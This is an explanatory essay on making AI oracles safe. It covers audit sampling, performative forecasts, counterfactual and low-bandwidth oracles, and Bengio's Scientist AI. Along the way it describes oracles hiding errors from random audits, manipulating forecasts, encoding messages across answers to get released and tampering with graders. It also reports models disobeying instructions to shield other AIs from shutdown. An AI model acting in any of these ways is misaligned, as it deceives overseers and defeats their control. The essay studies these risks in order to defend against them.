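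The Lean code that came with a paper did not always cover its main result. Xena found that, of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the code does not confirm the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and readers could discover this by opening the file, but anyone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

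For mathematics, the release supports a simple way to use an oracle: ask thousands of hard questions, discard the failures with little loss, and have a machine check as many of the successes as possible. Understanding the successes still takes a lot of work, because a proof checker can establish in an afternoon that a theorem is true but cannot explain why it matters. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for any of the results, but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. He gave this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research.

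### Why the result does not carry over to biology

A complete formal proof contains everything needed to verify it. But however good the reasoning behind a claim that compound 417 stops a bacterium's growth, someone has to check it by trying to grow the bacterium in the presence of the compound.

Mathematics can still help with part of the work. The oracle might write down equations for how the bacterial population grows and dies, then prove in Lean that a certain dose drives the population to zero. The proof would be correct for the equations, but the dose may fail in a patient if a few bacteria survive by lying dormant and the equations leave this out. A formal statement can similarly differ from what a mathematician meant by it, but careful reading can reveal that mistake, while finding what the equations leave out requires an experiment.

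The consequences of failure also differ. OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems and publish results on 372 because each failed attempt wasted only computing time. If an oracle proposed 4,000 treatments and 9% of them worked, about 3,600 would fail. Cheap laboratory tests would eliminate many of these, but doctors could identify the rest only by testing them on animals or people, because a compound that kills bacteria in a dish may still be toxic, break down in the liver or never reach the infection.

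The model may also be so good at mathematics partly because proofs are easy to check. Developers can automatically reward a model for millions of proofs that pass, but they have no comparable supply of clinical outcomes. Marcus suggested that the new system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only combine Lean with artificial training data in a way that does not generalise beyond verifiable subjects. The release does not show which is right, because every problem in it came from mathematics or theoretical computer science.

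An oracle for biology is still an option. The laboratory's question about 1,024 compounds is still a good one, because a technician can check each positive answer in a day or two. But the advantage will probably shrink as the questions move from the dish to the patient and then to the health system, even if the oracle's answers are just as good.

### What random checks can find

When people cannot afford to check every answer, they can check a random sample. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong and they check n of them, the probability of finding at least one error is

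1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here (1 − p) is the chance that any one answer is right, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n checked answers are right. The formula assumes that the supply of answers is large, that errors are independent, and that the check catches every error.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that 60 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
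| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Suppose the oracle recommends 20 of the 1,024 compounds and gives the other 1,004 almost no chance of working. The chemists test all 20, so they will find any that it wrongly recommended. They would normally never test the other 1,004, but to see whether the oracle is rejecting good compounds, they also test a random 60 of them.

If the oracle is careless and 5% of its rejections are wrong, about 50 good compounds are among the rejects, and the chemists will find at least one about 95% of the time. Now suppose that the oracle has a goal of its own that the best compound would obstruct. It gives that compound a low score and answers honestly about everything else. The chemists will catch it only if the compound is among their 60, and the chance of that is 60 in 1,004, or 6%. The other 94% of the time, the audit finds nothing wrong and the chemists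 trust the oracle more than before.

A random audit can therefore estimate the average error rate well, but it is unlikely to find a rare error, whether the system placed it deliberately or nobody intended it. Someone who had checked 60 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts at random would have had only a 23% chance of picking at least one of the three that the company withdrew, and would still have had to notice the sign error.

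If 5% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who reads a random sample of 60 and recognises every wrong answer has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only half of the wrong answers, her chance falls to 78%. This matters most for prose proofs and policy advice, where reviewers are most likely to miss errors.

People can do better by choosing what to check according to its consequences. The laboratory should test every compound it intends to develop, and mathematicians should formalise the theorems on which many other results depend. With a proof checker, mathematicians may not need to sample, because a computer can check every proof and catch even deliberate errors in the reasoning, though they would still have to read the statements of the theorems. The only complete check on the rejected compounds is to test all 1,004, but that would leave the chemists with little reason to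 consult the oracle.

### Limiting the oracle to technical subjects

Another approach is to make deliberate errors harder to plan by limiting what the system knows about people. To hide the best compound for a purpose, a system has to know which answers people will act on, which they will check and what they will do if a compound seems useless. A system that knows only chemistry may make many mistakes, but it has much less basis for choosing one that people will miss.

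*Thinking inside the box* considered limits on subject matter in 2012. It judged that oracles confined to narrow technical questions are relatively safe, provided that people can verify the confinement. That condition is hard to meet. A laboratory can easily make a rule that researchers may ask only about chemistry, and could use software to reject other questions, but the system may still know a great deal about the researchers.

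*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes limiting what the AI knows. In this design, called "STEM AI", developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, without models of people. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside these subjects. Hubinger expected that a model without detailed knowledge of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

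The transparency tools are essential because scientific data also contains traces of the people who produced it. The laboratory's list of 1,024 compounds reflects what its chemists considered promising and could afford. Past results show which experiments they repeated and which they abandoned. A capable enough model might learn something about its users from this data, even if it had never been given any ordinary prose. Leaving people out of the training data reduces what the model can learn about them, but only a reliable examination of the trained network could show whether it had learned nothing.

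One objection is that much of science concerns people. Whether an antibiotic works in practice depends partly on whether patients finish the course. A trial's results may depend on how patients describe their pain. Economics is almost entirely about what people want, believe and do. An oracle that knew nothing about people could answer few of the questions in these fields, although many of those questions are among the ones where better answers would help most.

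A system may need some knowledge of people to give a useful answer, even about chemistry. To explain clearly why compound 417 should work, it has to judge what its readers already know, which step will confuse them and what they will take for granted. STEM AI could return a formal proof or a column of probabilities without knowing these things. People could check the proof by machine and the probabilities by experiment, but they might not understand either. However, the knowledge that helps a system explain an answer well also helps it make a wrong answer convincing.

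A laboratory could have a model trained only on chemistry rank the compounds and a general model explain the ranking. The general model could still mislead the chemists about the reasons, but it could not change which compounds they tested if they had recorded the ranking first. This works well for compounds because the measurements do not depend on the explanation. It would help little in medicine or economics, where the answer itself requires knowledge of people.

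Today's leading models make the proposal harder to adopt because they learn a great deal about how people think, argue and make mistakes from the human text in their pre-training. A laboratory that asks such a model only technical questions has limited the conversation, but has not built STEM AI. Even the model that wrote OpenAI's manuscripts writes in English for mathematicians, which it could hardly do without having learned from human writing.

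Narrow scientific models exist. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from protein sequences and structures instead of prose. But it answers one kind of question, while OpenAI's model produced results across much of mathematics. Nobody has shown that a model trained without human writing could match that range, though nobody seems to have made a comparable effort to build one. For now, a laboratory that wants the safety benefit of a domain limit probably has to accept a much narrower oracle. The laboratory would still need other precautions, because a system that knows only chemistry can give a correct recipe for a poison.

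## Rewarding accuracy without rewarding influence

People who check an oracle's answers can also train it by rewarding the ones that turn out right. This is harmless for the 1,024 compounds, because a bacterium grows or dies regardless of the forecast. But a forecast about a research programme, a hospital or a company reaches people who can change the outcome. A system rewarded for answers that come true can then get more reward by predicting the world better, or by giving answers that make the world easier to predict.

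The system can also gain reward by influencing the person who asks. If the reward adds up over many questions, the system does better when people ask easier questions, give it more computing time or check less carefully. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assumed a worse case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the system from its box, and release would bring the highest possible reward. They did not show that such an answer exists. They reasoned that a design that is safe under this assumption is also safe under milder ones.

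### The squared-error rule

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. It is proper if reporting one's true estimate gives the highest expected reward, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A common example penalises the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

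Suppose the oracle's true estimate is that compound 417 has a 60% chance of stopping the bacterium. If it reports a probability p, its expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p² = (p − 0.6)² + 0.24.

An honest report of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a report of 50% and 0.33 for an overconfident 90%. The squared term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p is 0.6. The same rule works for quantities such as profits, where the best report is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models is also proper.

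The remaining 0.24 comes from uncertainty about the event itself. For an event with probability q, it equals q × (1 − q), which is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The system cannot reduce this part of the penalty unless its forecast can affect q, in which case it can do so by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A performative prediction is one that changes the event it predicts because people read it and react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to "performative utterance", a term from the philosophy of language for speech that does something, such as making a promise. In the survey's credit-scoring example, once customers know that a bank uses a model to predict who will default, some change the financial details the model uses, and its predictions stop working.

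*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that under suitable conditions some forecast stays true after people have read it. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point, because people react to it in a way that produces the outcome it predicted.

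Even when an honest answer exists, a proper scoring rule may not reward it. Suppose a foundation asks an oracle how likely a laboratory's antibiotic programme is to produce a usable drug, and gives the programme more money the higher the forecast. Publishing a forecast p makes the real probability 0.2 + 0.5p. Only a forecast of 40% matches the resulting probability, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and its expected squared-error penalty is 0.24. If the oracle announces 0% instead, the programme gets no money and its real chance of success falls to 20%. The expected penalty is then 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20, the lowest possible. The best-scoring forecast is therefore false, and it halves the programme's chance of success compared with the honest one. The rule doesn't favour failure as such, but the programme's outcome is easier to predict without funding.

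Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this is the normal case. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations like the foundation's where only one answer is honest and another scores better. If readers' reactions vary smoothly and in a sufficiently random way, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what happens after its release, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the probabilities in the best-scoring forecast were an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true ones. These were toy models with randomly generated reactions, so we can infer little about real forecasts from that number.

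A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules under which the report with the highest expected score is as close to honest as the designers want, provided the designers know a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the outcome. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

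How developers train the system also matters. In the foundation example, the oracle reached 0% by considering how each possible forecast would change the outcome. Training can instead treat each outcome as given and move the next forecast towards it. If the oracle started at 0%, it would see a success rate of 20% and forecast that next time. It would then see 30%, then 35%, and gradually approach the honest forecast of 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several training methods of this kind lead to forecasts that stay true once made, or nearly so. This is reassuring about models that learn by ordinary prediction, but less so about models that developers reward for results over long tasks.

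An honest answer can still do harm when more than one answer would be honest. In another example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and frightened readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Their expected penalties under squared error are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the 10% and 90% forecasts tie for the best score of the three, although a run is unlikely under one and likely under the other. Training that treats outcomes as unaffected by the forecasts does not choose between them by score. It ends at 10% if the forecasts start below 60% and at 90% if they start above, so the likelihood of a run would depend on where the forecasts happened to start.

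Accurate forecasts can also be of little use. Perdomo proved that, with reasonable amounts of data and computing, developers can always find forecasts that stay calibrated after people react to them, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But he also showed that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For instance, a model might give every patient a 50% chance of recovery, and doctors might respond in a way that makes this true for every patient.

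*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a simple test for whether a model already exploits its influence. The laboratory would tell the model that researchers will try to do whatever the model predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. It would ask again after telling the model that the researchers will ignore the answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when it expects people to follow its predictions, it may be choosing a future that is easy to predict. The test assumes that the model believes what the researchers tell it.

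### An accuracy score that rose by itself

An experiment with human participants shows how a predictor's accuracy score can improve without the predictor getting better. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, adapted Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about making a choice that someone has already predicted. Participants could take only Box B or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. Participants knew this rule but not the prediction, and knew that their choice could no longer change the contents. Whatever the AI had predicted, taking both boxes paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

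In Study 4, which ran in January 2026, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. A program stood in for the AI and always predicted one box for 100 participants and both boxes for the other 101. Although its predictions never changed, the share that matched people's choices rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6%.

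Naito and Shirado called the pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but learning from the payoffs may explain most of it. The rise came from the group for whom the program always predicted both boxes. Their Box B was always empty, so taking it alone paid nothing, and many of them learned to take both and collect the dollar. By the last round, 69.4% did. They might have learned the same thing if a machine had left Box B empty with no mention of prediction, and Study 4 had no comparison group that could rule this out.

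Either explanation leads to the same problem for someone rewarding an oracle. A score based on outcomes would have credited the program with a gain of 8.5 percentage points that came entirely from changes in people's behaviour. Developers choosing between several programs by their scores in the last round would have favoured the one that always predicted two boxes, which also left its participants with the least money.

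### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. A session works as follows.

1. People specify a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and set up an automated system to measure it.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The oracle cannot predict or influence this decision.
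4. If the device does not erase the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. The automated system waits until F is known, compares it with the stored answer and gives the oracle its score.

Let E be the event of erasure, and let I_E equal 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

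R = I_E × S(F, o).

If erasure has probability ε, the expected reward is ε times the expected value of S(F, o) given E. The oracle cannot change ε, so only its expected score after an erasure matters. In that case nobody has read o, so F cannot depend on it. A proper rule rewards honesty under this condition, so the best report is the expected value of F given erasure, written E(F | E).

The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer under this scheme, because the answer can work only if someone reads it, and by then the oracle has already received a reward of zero. People still get a useful answer, because the oracle has to respond before it knows whether the device will erase its answer.

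*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) described the design in machine learning terms, as ordinary training on correct answers with the training questions drawn at random from the real ones. Dai quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if the learner cannot predict which questions will be graded, those questions cannot differ noticeably from the ones whose answers people use. A system that performs well when graded should therefore also perform well when people rely on it.

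Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies. If nobody read a forecast, company number i earned a profit of 26 − i, so the profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units learned to forecast the profits, and received feedback only when its forecast was erased unread. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts that people read did not, because the network was correctly predicting what the profits would have been if nobody had read them.

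Company 20 would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast. If people read a forecast x, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, or 4.2 + 0.6x. The question "How much will it earn?" then has three possible answers.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would it earn if nobody read a forecast? | 26 − 20 | 6 |
| What will it earn after people read a forecast of 6? | 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 | 7.8 |
| Which forecast stays true after people read it? | x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so 0.4x = 4.2 | 10.5 |

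The counterfactual oracle answers 6. Publishing 7.8 instead would still be wrong, because people would react to the new number and the profit would be 8.88. Publishing 8.88 would produce a profit of about 9.53, and further corrections would approach 10.5. An investor who wants to know how sound the business is may well prefer 6, since 4.5 of the 10.5 comes from the forecast itself. But a tax office estimating next year's revenue needs a number that will still be right after publication.

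### Limits of unread answers

When the device erases the oracle's answer, people must still test the question themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if people test the treatment every time its answer is erased. The laboratory can run these tests for the 1,024 compounds, but for a new drug it would have to run a randomised trial without knowing whether the oracle had rated the drug promising or dangerous.

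Designs are even harder to handle, because if the laboratory asks for a new molecule and the device erases the answer, an automated system has to make and test a molecule that no person has seen. That would connect the oracle's output directly to laboratory equipment, which the restriction to answers was meant to prevent. The counterfactual oracle is therefore much better suited to forecasting quantities that people have specified in advance than to inventing things.

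People also lose some answers, and they cannot simply ask again. If the laboratory responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading its answer, the first oracle may foresee this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) offers a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning. People then never lose a real answer, but they have to rely on that model to correctly represent a world in which no one reads the answer.

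A more basic objection is that the answer may no longer hold once someone reads it. Jobst Heitzig argued in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that anyone who reads a forecast made on the assumption that nobody will read it already knows the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, even an honest forecast can mislead.

For warnings, however, it is often more useful to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A health ministry that asks about next winter's epidemic wants to know how bad it will be without further measures, and hopes its response will make the outcome better than forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify future risks.

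Even an unread answer may affect what people do if they know that someone has consulted the oracle. In Naito and Shirado's Study 2, 15.3% of participants took only Box B when a random generator had supposedly filled it. When they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, 45.0% did so, or 42.0% if they had chatted with it first, although nobody had shown them the prediction. The counterfactual oracle still has no reason to manipulate people, because the content of an erased answer has no effect. But knowing that a question was asked can change how people behave, so anyone who wants a forecast of a world in which nobody asked would have to keep the question secret.

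### Forecasts for each possible decision

Some questions have no honest answer until people reword them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In its simplified model, the outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. A forecast of 90% leads to distancing and few cases, while a forecast of 10% leads to no distancing and many cases, so any number the forecaster publishes turns out wrong.

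The solution is to ask the AI for two forecasts, such as few cases with distancing and many without it. Both remain true whichever policy the government chooses. This works if the forecasts affect the outcome only through the government's decision, and nothing else influences both that decision and the outcome. It would fail if the forecasts also frightened people into staying at home without being told to.

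The usual scoring rules, however, can reward lies about options that people do not take. Suppose the laboratory can fund one of two research programmes and asks for each one's chance of success. The oracle's true estimates are 50% for programme A and 10% for programme B. If it reports them honestly, the laboratory funds A and the expected squared-error penalty is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 5% chance, the laboratory funds B, the expected penalty falls to 0.09, and nobody tests the false claim about A.

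Boeken and colleagues proved a general version of this problem and proposed two solutions. One is to tie the oracle's score to how well things turn out for the decision maker, so that steering the laboratory towards the worse programme lowers that score. The other is to replace the usual score with an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities that it brought about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes an older remedy, in which the decision maker picks at random and gives every option some chance. The laboratory would then sometimes have to fund a programme that looks hopeless. The paper instead proposes that several predictors compete, so that one predictor's gain is another's loss. No predictor then gains an advantage by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict.

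### Choosing from a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a short list of answers that people have approved in advance. This limits what the system can say, whereas the counterfactual oracle design changes what the system gains from its answers. People read every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, but even if it would prefer an answer that would get it released, that answer is not on the list.

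The compound question fits this design well. The laboratory approves 1,024 catalogue numbers and the oracle returns one of them. That answer carries 10 bits, too little for an argument, a program or a threat. Asking instead for the best twenty compounds, in no particular order, would allow about 139 bits. In exchange for this safety, the laboratory gives up the probabilities, the reasons and any compound that is not in its library.

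The chemists need something to compare the choice with before they can reward it. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered the similar problem of choosing a research project. They suggested that people fund both the recommended project and a random one from the list, and base the reward on how much better the recommended one does. The chemists could likewise test both the chosen compound and a random one. They could use their own judgement of which did better, so the method also works for questions without a clear numerical answer.

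Because people read the answer, the best answer to the question must stay the same after they read it. The question about the bacterium meets this condition, but "Which company's shares will rise most next week?" fails it if investors buy whatever the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought the worst questions for this design were those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

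Each question must also have its own reward, with nothing carried over to the next. One catalogue number is harmless, but a hundred of them carry 1,000 bits, enough for a message of 125 characters. A system that earned rewards across all hundred questions might accept a few bad scores to send such a message, if doing so led people to give it easier questions or more control. With separate rewards, it has no reason to accept those bad scores.

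Developers cannot ensure this through the reward formula alone. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Hubinger pointed out that some training methods run many copies of a model and keep those with the best record over time, which selects for systems that do well across questions even if each question is scored separately. Ordinary gradient-based training, which adjusts the weights after each question, discourages a system from giving up reward on the present question to gain more on later ones. Hubinger still thought it plausible that such training would produce a system that cared about later questions, because such a system might be simpler or more natural to learn.

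Splitting a question between two oracles can undo the protection. Suppose people are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but are not sure about 10-bit messages. They number the compounds in binary and ask one oracle for the first five digits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 options, but together they can produce any of 1,024 messages, including one that people would not have approved. If both are rewarded only after people have read the whole number, each can gain by supplying half of a message that gets the oracles released.

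The split is safe if people can check and reward the first half of the answer before they ask for the second. The chemists might mix the 32 compounds that share the first five digits into a single culture. If the bacterium stopped growing, they would reward the first oracle, shut it down and only then consult the second. This would work only if the compounds did not interfere with one another. Many questions allow no such test. For example, half of a password or proof may be worthless without the rest.

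### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig accepted that an oracle's answers will influence people, who usually ask for that reason, and tried to remove the oracle's choice about how. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors' funding depends on the answer. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be self-fulfilling, although 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different forecast would start a drift away from it. An oracle that picks one of the three is choosing the founder's chance of success on some basis other than her question. If it can choose freely, training might teach it to favour outcomes that are easy to predict.

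Heitzig proposed that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. Readers may act on any part of the set. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result when they do. Several sets may meet this condition, so the oracle reports the smallest, which always exists.

A computer can build the set step by step. It starts with the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer, which Heitzig set at 0.4 for the startup. Announcing 0.4 would lower the real chance to about 0.31, so the computer adds 0.31 to the set. It then adds the probabilities that would result if people acted on 0.31, or on both values together, and continues until no new values appear. The finished set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.4. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because repeatedly correcting a forecast that starts at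 0.4 brings it down to 0.1.

Leaving out the optimistic forecasts may seem unfair to the founder, so Heitzig offered an even-handed version that must include the starting value and every individual forecast that would come true. For the startup, this gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. The answer is honest and leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the founder could probably have guessed it without the oracle.

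The answer is simpler under stricter conditions. People's reaction must change smoothly with the forecast, a higher forecast must never lower the outcome, and announcing a range must not produce a result outside those its individual values would produce. If the oracle must also report an interval, its answer runs from the outcome without a forecast to the value that repeated correction approaches. The startup doesn't meet the condition about ranges, because uncertainty unsettles the founder and pulls her chances back towards 0.4. If company 20 does meet it, the oracle would report the interval from 6 to 10.5. An investor could then see what the company would earn without publicity and how high publicity could raise its earnings.

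The construction needs an estimate of how people would react to every possible answer, including those never given. Developers can score only the outcome of the answer that the oracle publishes, and Heitzig left open how to estimate the other reactions. People also have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. That choice matters a great deal to the founder, but they make it openly and in advance. In Scientist AI, the predictor instead learns to treat its own published answer as an intervention from outside.

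### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Protection | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that treats outcomes as given | No reward for choosing a forecast by its effects | Chance may decide which self-fulfilling forecast the system reaches | Nothing else in development selects for influence |
| Counterfactual oracle | Answers that people read earn nothing | Lost answers, blind tests, forecasts for an unread world | Unpredictable erasure and a secure grader |
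| Conditional forecasts | The correct forecasts do not depend on which option people choose | Special scoring, or sometimes choosing a bad option | The forecast acts only through the listed decisions |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | No answers outside the approved list | No explanations or new ideas | Every listed answer is safe, and reward ends with each question |
| Set-valued oracle | A fixed rule replaces the system's choice of forecast | The range may be too wide to use | Good estimates of reactions to answers nobody has given |

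The laboratory loses little by using a low-bandwidth oracle for the compounds, and even under ordinary scoring the system cannot raise its score by influencing the bacterium. The foundation's question about the antibiotic programme is harder because the forecast can affect the result, mainly through funding. Conditional forecasts, with one estimate for each level of funding, probably suit it best. To give the system an incentive to estimate honestly, the foundation would have to vary its grants somewhat at random, which may be difficult to explain to the applicants.

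Wei Dai considered it "wrong or misleading" to call the counterfactual and low-bandwidth designs safe, because several dangers remain. For example, an oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will one day control its rewards, and give answers now that serve that future controller. Dai initially wrote that a system could not cheat a grader that only compares a stored answer with an independent measurement. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the grader is a physical machine, which a capable system might find a way to tamper with.

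Wei Dai concluded that the harder problem is what the system learns to pursue. Training might produce a system that tries to make its answer match the measurement, or one that tries to make the grader record a small error. As long as neither has a chance to tamper, both give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. Even a system that tries to match the measurement might do so by changing the measurement. Developers would need a system that minimises its error as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does, and Wei Dai thought this a rather unnatural thing for training to produce.

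## Training a predictor that has no goals of its own

The Scientist AI programme aims to design training that produces a predictor that ignores its own influence on events, something Wei Dai thought unnatural. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that he founded for this work. Most earlier writers on oracles assumed that developers would end up with a capable system that might have goals, and looked for ways to confine it. Bengio instead wants to train a system that is very unlikely to form preferences.

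Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compared a predictor without goals to the laws of physics, which can be used to make predictions but include no preference for any state of the world. He had in mind an idealised theoretical scientist who tries to explain the data but does not plan experiments.

Models can pick up goals in pre-training as well as from post-training rewards, because they learn to imitate people, who have goals. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that some models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown, and he attributed this to pre-training. The behaviour is hard to explain as a way of earning rewards, but people do protect others like themselves. If he is right, developers would have to change what models learn from human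 text as well as drop reinforcement learning.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed combining a world model, which would generate theories to explain the data, with a question-answering machine, which would use those theories to estimate probabilities. For the laboratory, the world model might produce several theories of why some compounds stop the bacterium. The question-answering machine would average their predictions for compound 417, giving more weight to theories that explained past measurements well. Dung and Mai observed in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that the proposal keeps neural networks but departs from the usual training method, since developers would eventually train both parts from scratch.

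In July 2026 Bengio and 15 co-authors released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out a revised design and a mathematical argument for its safety. The argument covers one component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

### One sentence from a drug paper

Suppose the training data includes a 2023 paper in which a fictional chemist named Lind writes, "Compound 417 stops the bacterium's growth." The laboratory training the predictor can be sure that Lind wrote this, but not that she was right. Software therefore stores the record "Lind wrote in 2023 that compound 417 stops the bacterium's growth", along with the journal and date. Bengio's team calls this kind of record a communication act.

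The team reserves a second format, factual syntax, for statements about the world itself. In the training data, only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements get this format. An instrument's reading of how cloudy a culture was after a day would qualify. The team calls the whole process contextualisation, and it turns possibly false text into true records. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, gave the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record shows that the company said so, and the Predictor still has to work out whether the product is safe.

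It is not always obvious which format a record should get. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but in his 2025 talk Bengio classed even claims in scientific papers as communication acts. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that sorts the records but does not supply a finished algorithm. If a false claim were recorded as a factual statement, the Predictor would treat it as settled.

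The next step is to estimate the probability that Lind's claim is true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a prior estimate and updating it on all the data. Suppose that 2% of compounds like these work, and that chemists publish a claim of success for 80% of those that do and 10% of those that don't. After reading Lind's paper, the ideal reasoner would give compound 417 a probability of

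(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.14.

The probability would rise to 57% if an independent laboratory with the same record of reliability published the same claim, but it would hardly change if Lind repeated it.

The Predictor has to learn such estimates from data that consists mostly of claims. So whenever a record reports a claim, the design requires training to include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations. The Predictor then has to assign a probability to compound 417 working, and its score depends on how well this and other explanations account for all the records, which might include Lind's paper, another chemist's failure to repeat her result and the readings from both experiments. Bengio's team expects the truth to explain the records better than a separate reason for each thing people wrote.

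A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes explanations for the Predictor to evaluate. It might propose that compound 417 blocks an enzyme the bacterium needs. Suppose the Predictor gives this a 10% chance, and estimates that the compound has a 95% chance of working if it blocks the enzyme and a 5% chance if it does not. Averaging over both cases gives

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14,

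which matches the direct answer. If the Predictor had directly answered 40%, the two results would conflict, and training would penalise the inconsistency. The explanation also helps the chemists, because it suggests that they should test the enzyme.

Ordinary language models often lack this kind of consistency. According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), earlier research found that these models' probabilities break even simple rules, such as the rule that the chances of a statement and its negation add up to 100%.

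Finally, the scaffold determines whether to release the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this number, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a listed harm with and without the release. Suppose the probability is 30% with the release and 1% without it. The release would then multiply the odds of harm by about 42, raising their natural logarithm by 3.7. If this rise reaches the designers' threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of a number. For compound 417, releasing the estimate would barely change the chance of harm, so the chemists would receive the 14% estimate.

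### Training that ignores consequences

Contextualisation is meant to stop the Predictor from absorbing goals by imitation. The other safeguard is consequence-invariant training, in which developers never reward or select the system for the effects of its deployed answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies this rule to the score that training optimises, to how each training step changes the system's weights, and to the choice of which saved version to keep. The rule covers predicted effects as well as real ones.

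| Training practice | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a fixed set of past records | Yes | The system's future answers cannot change the records |
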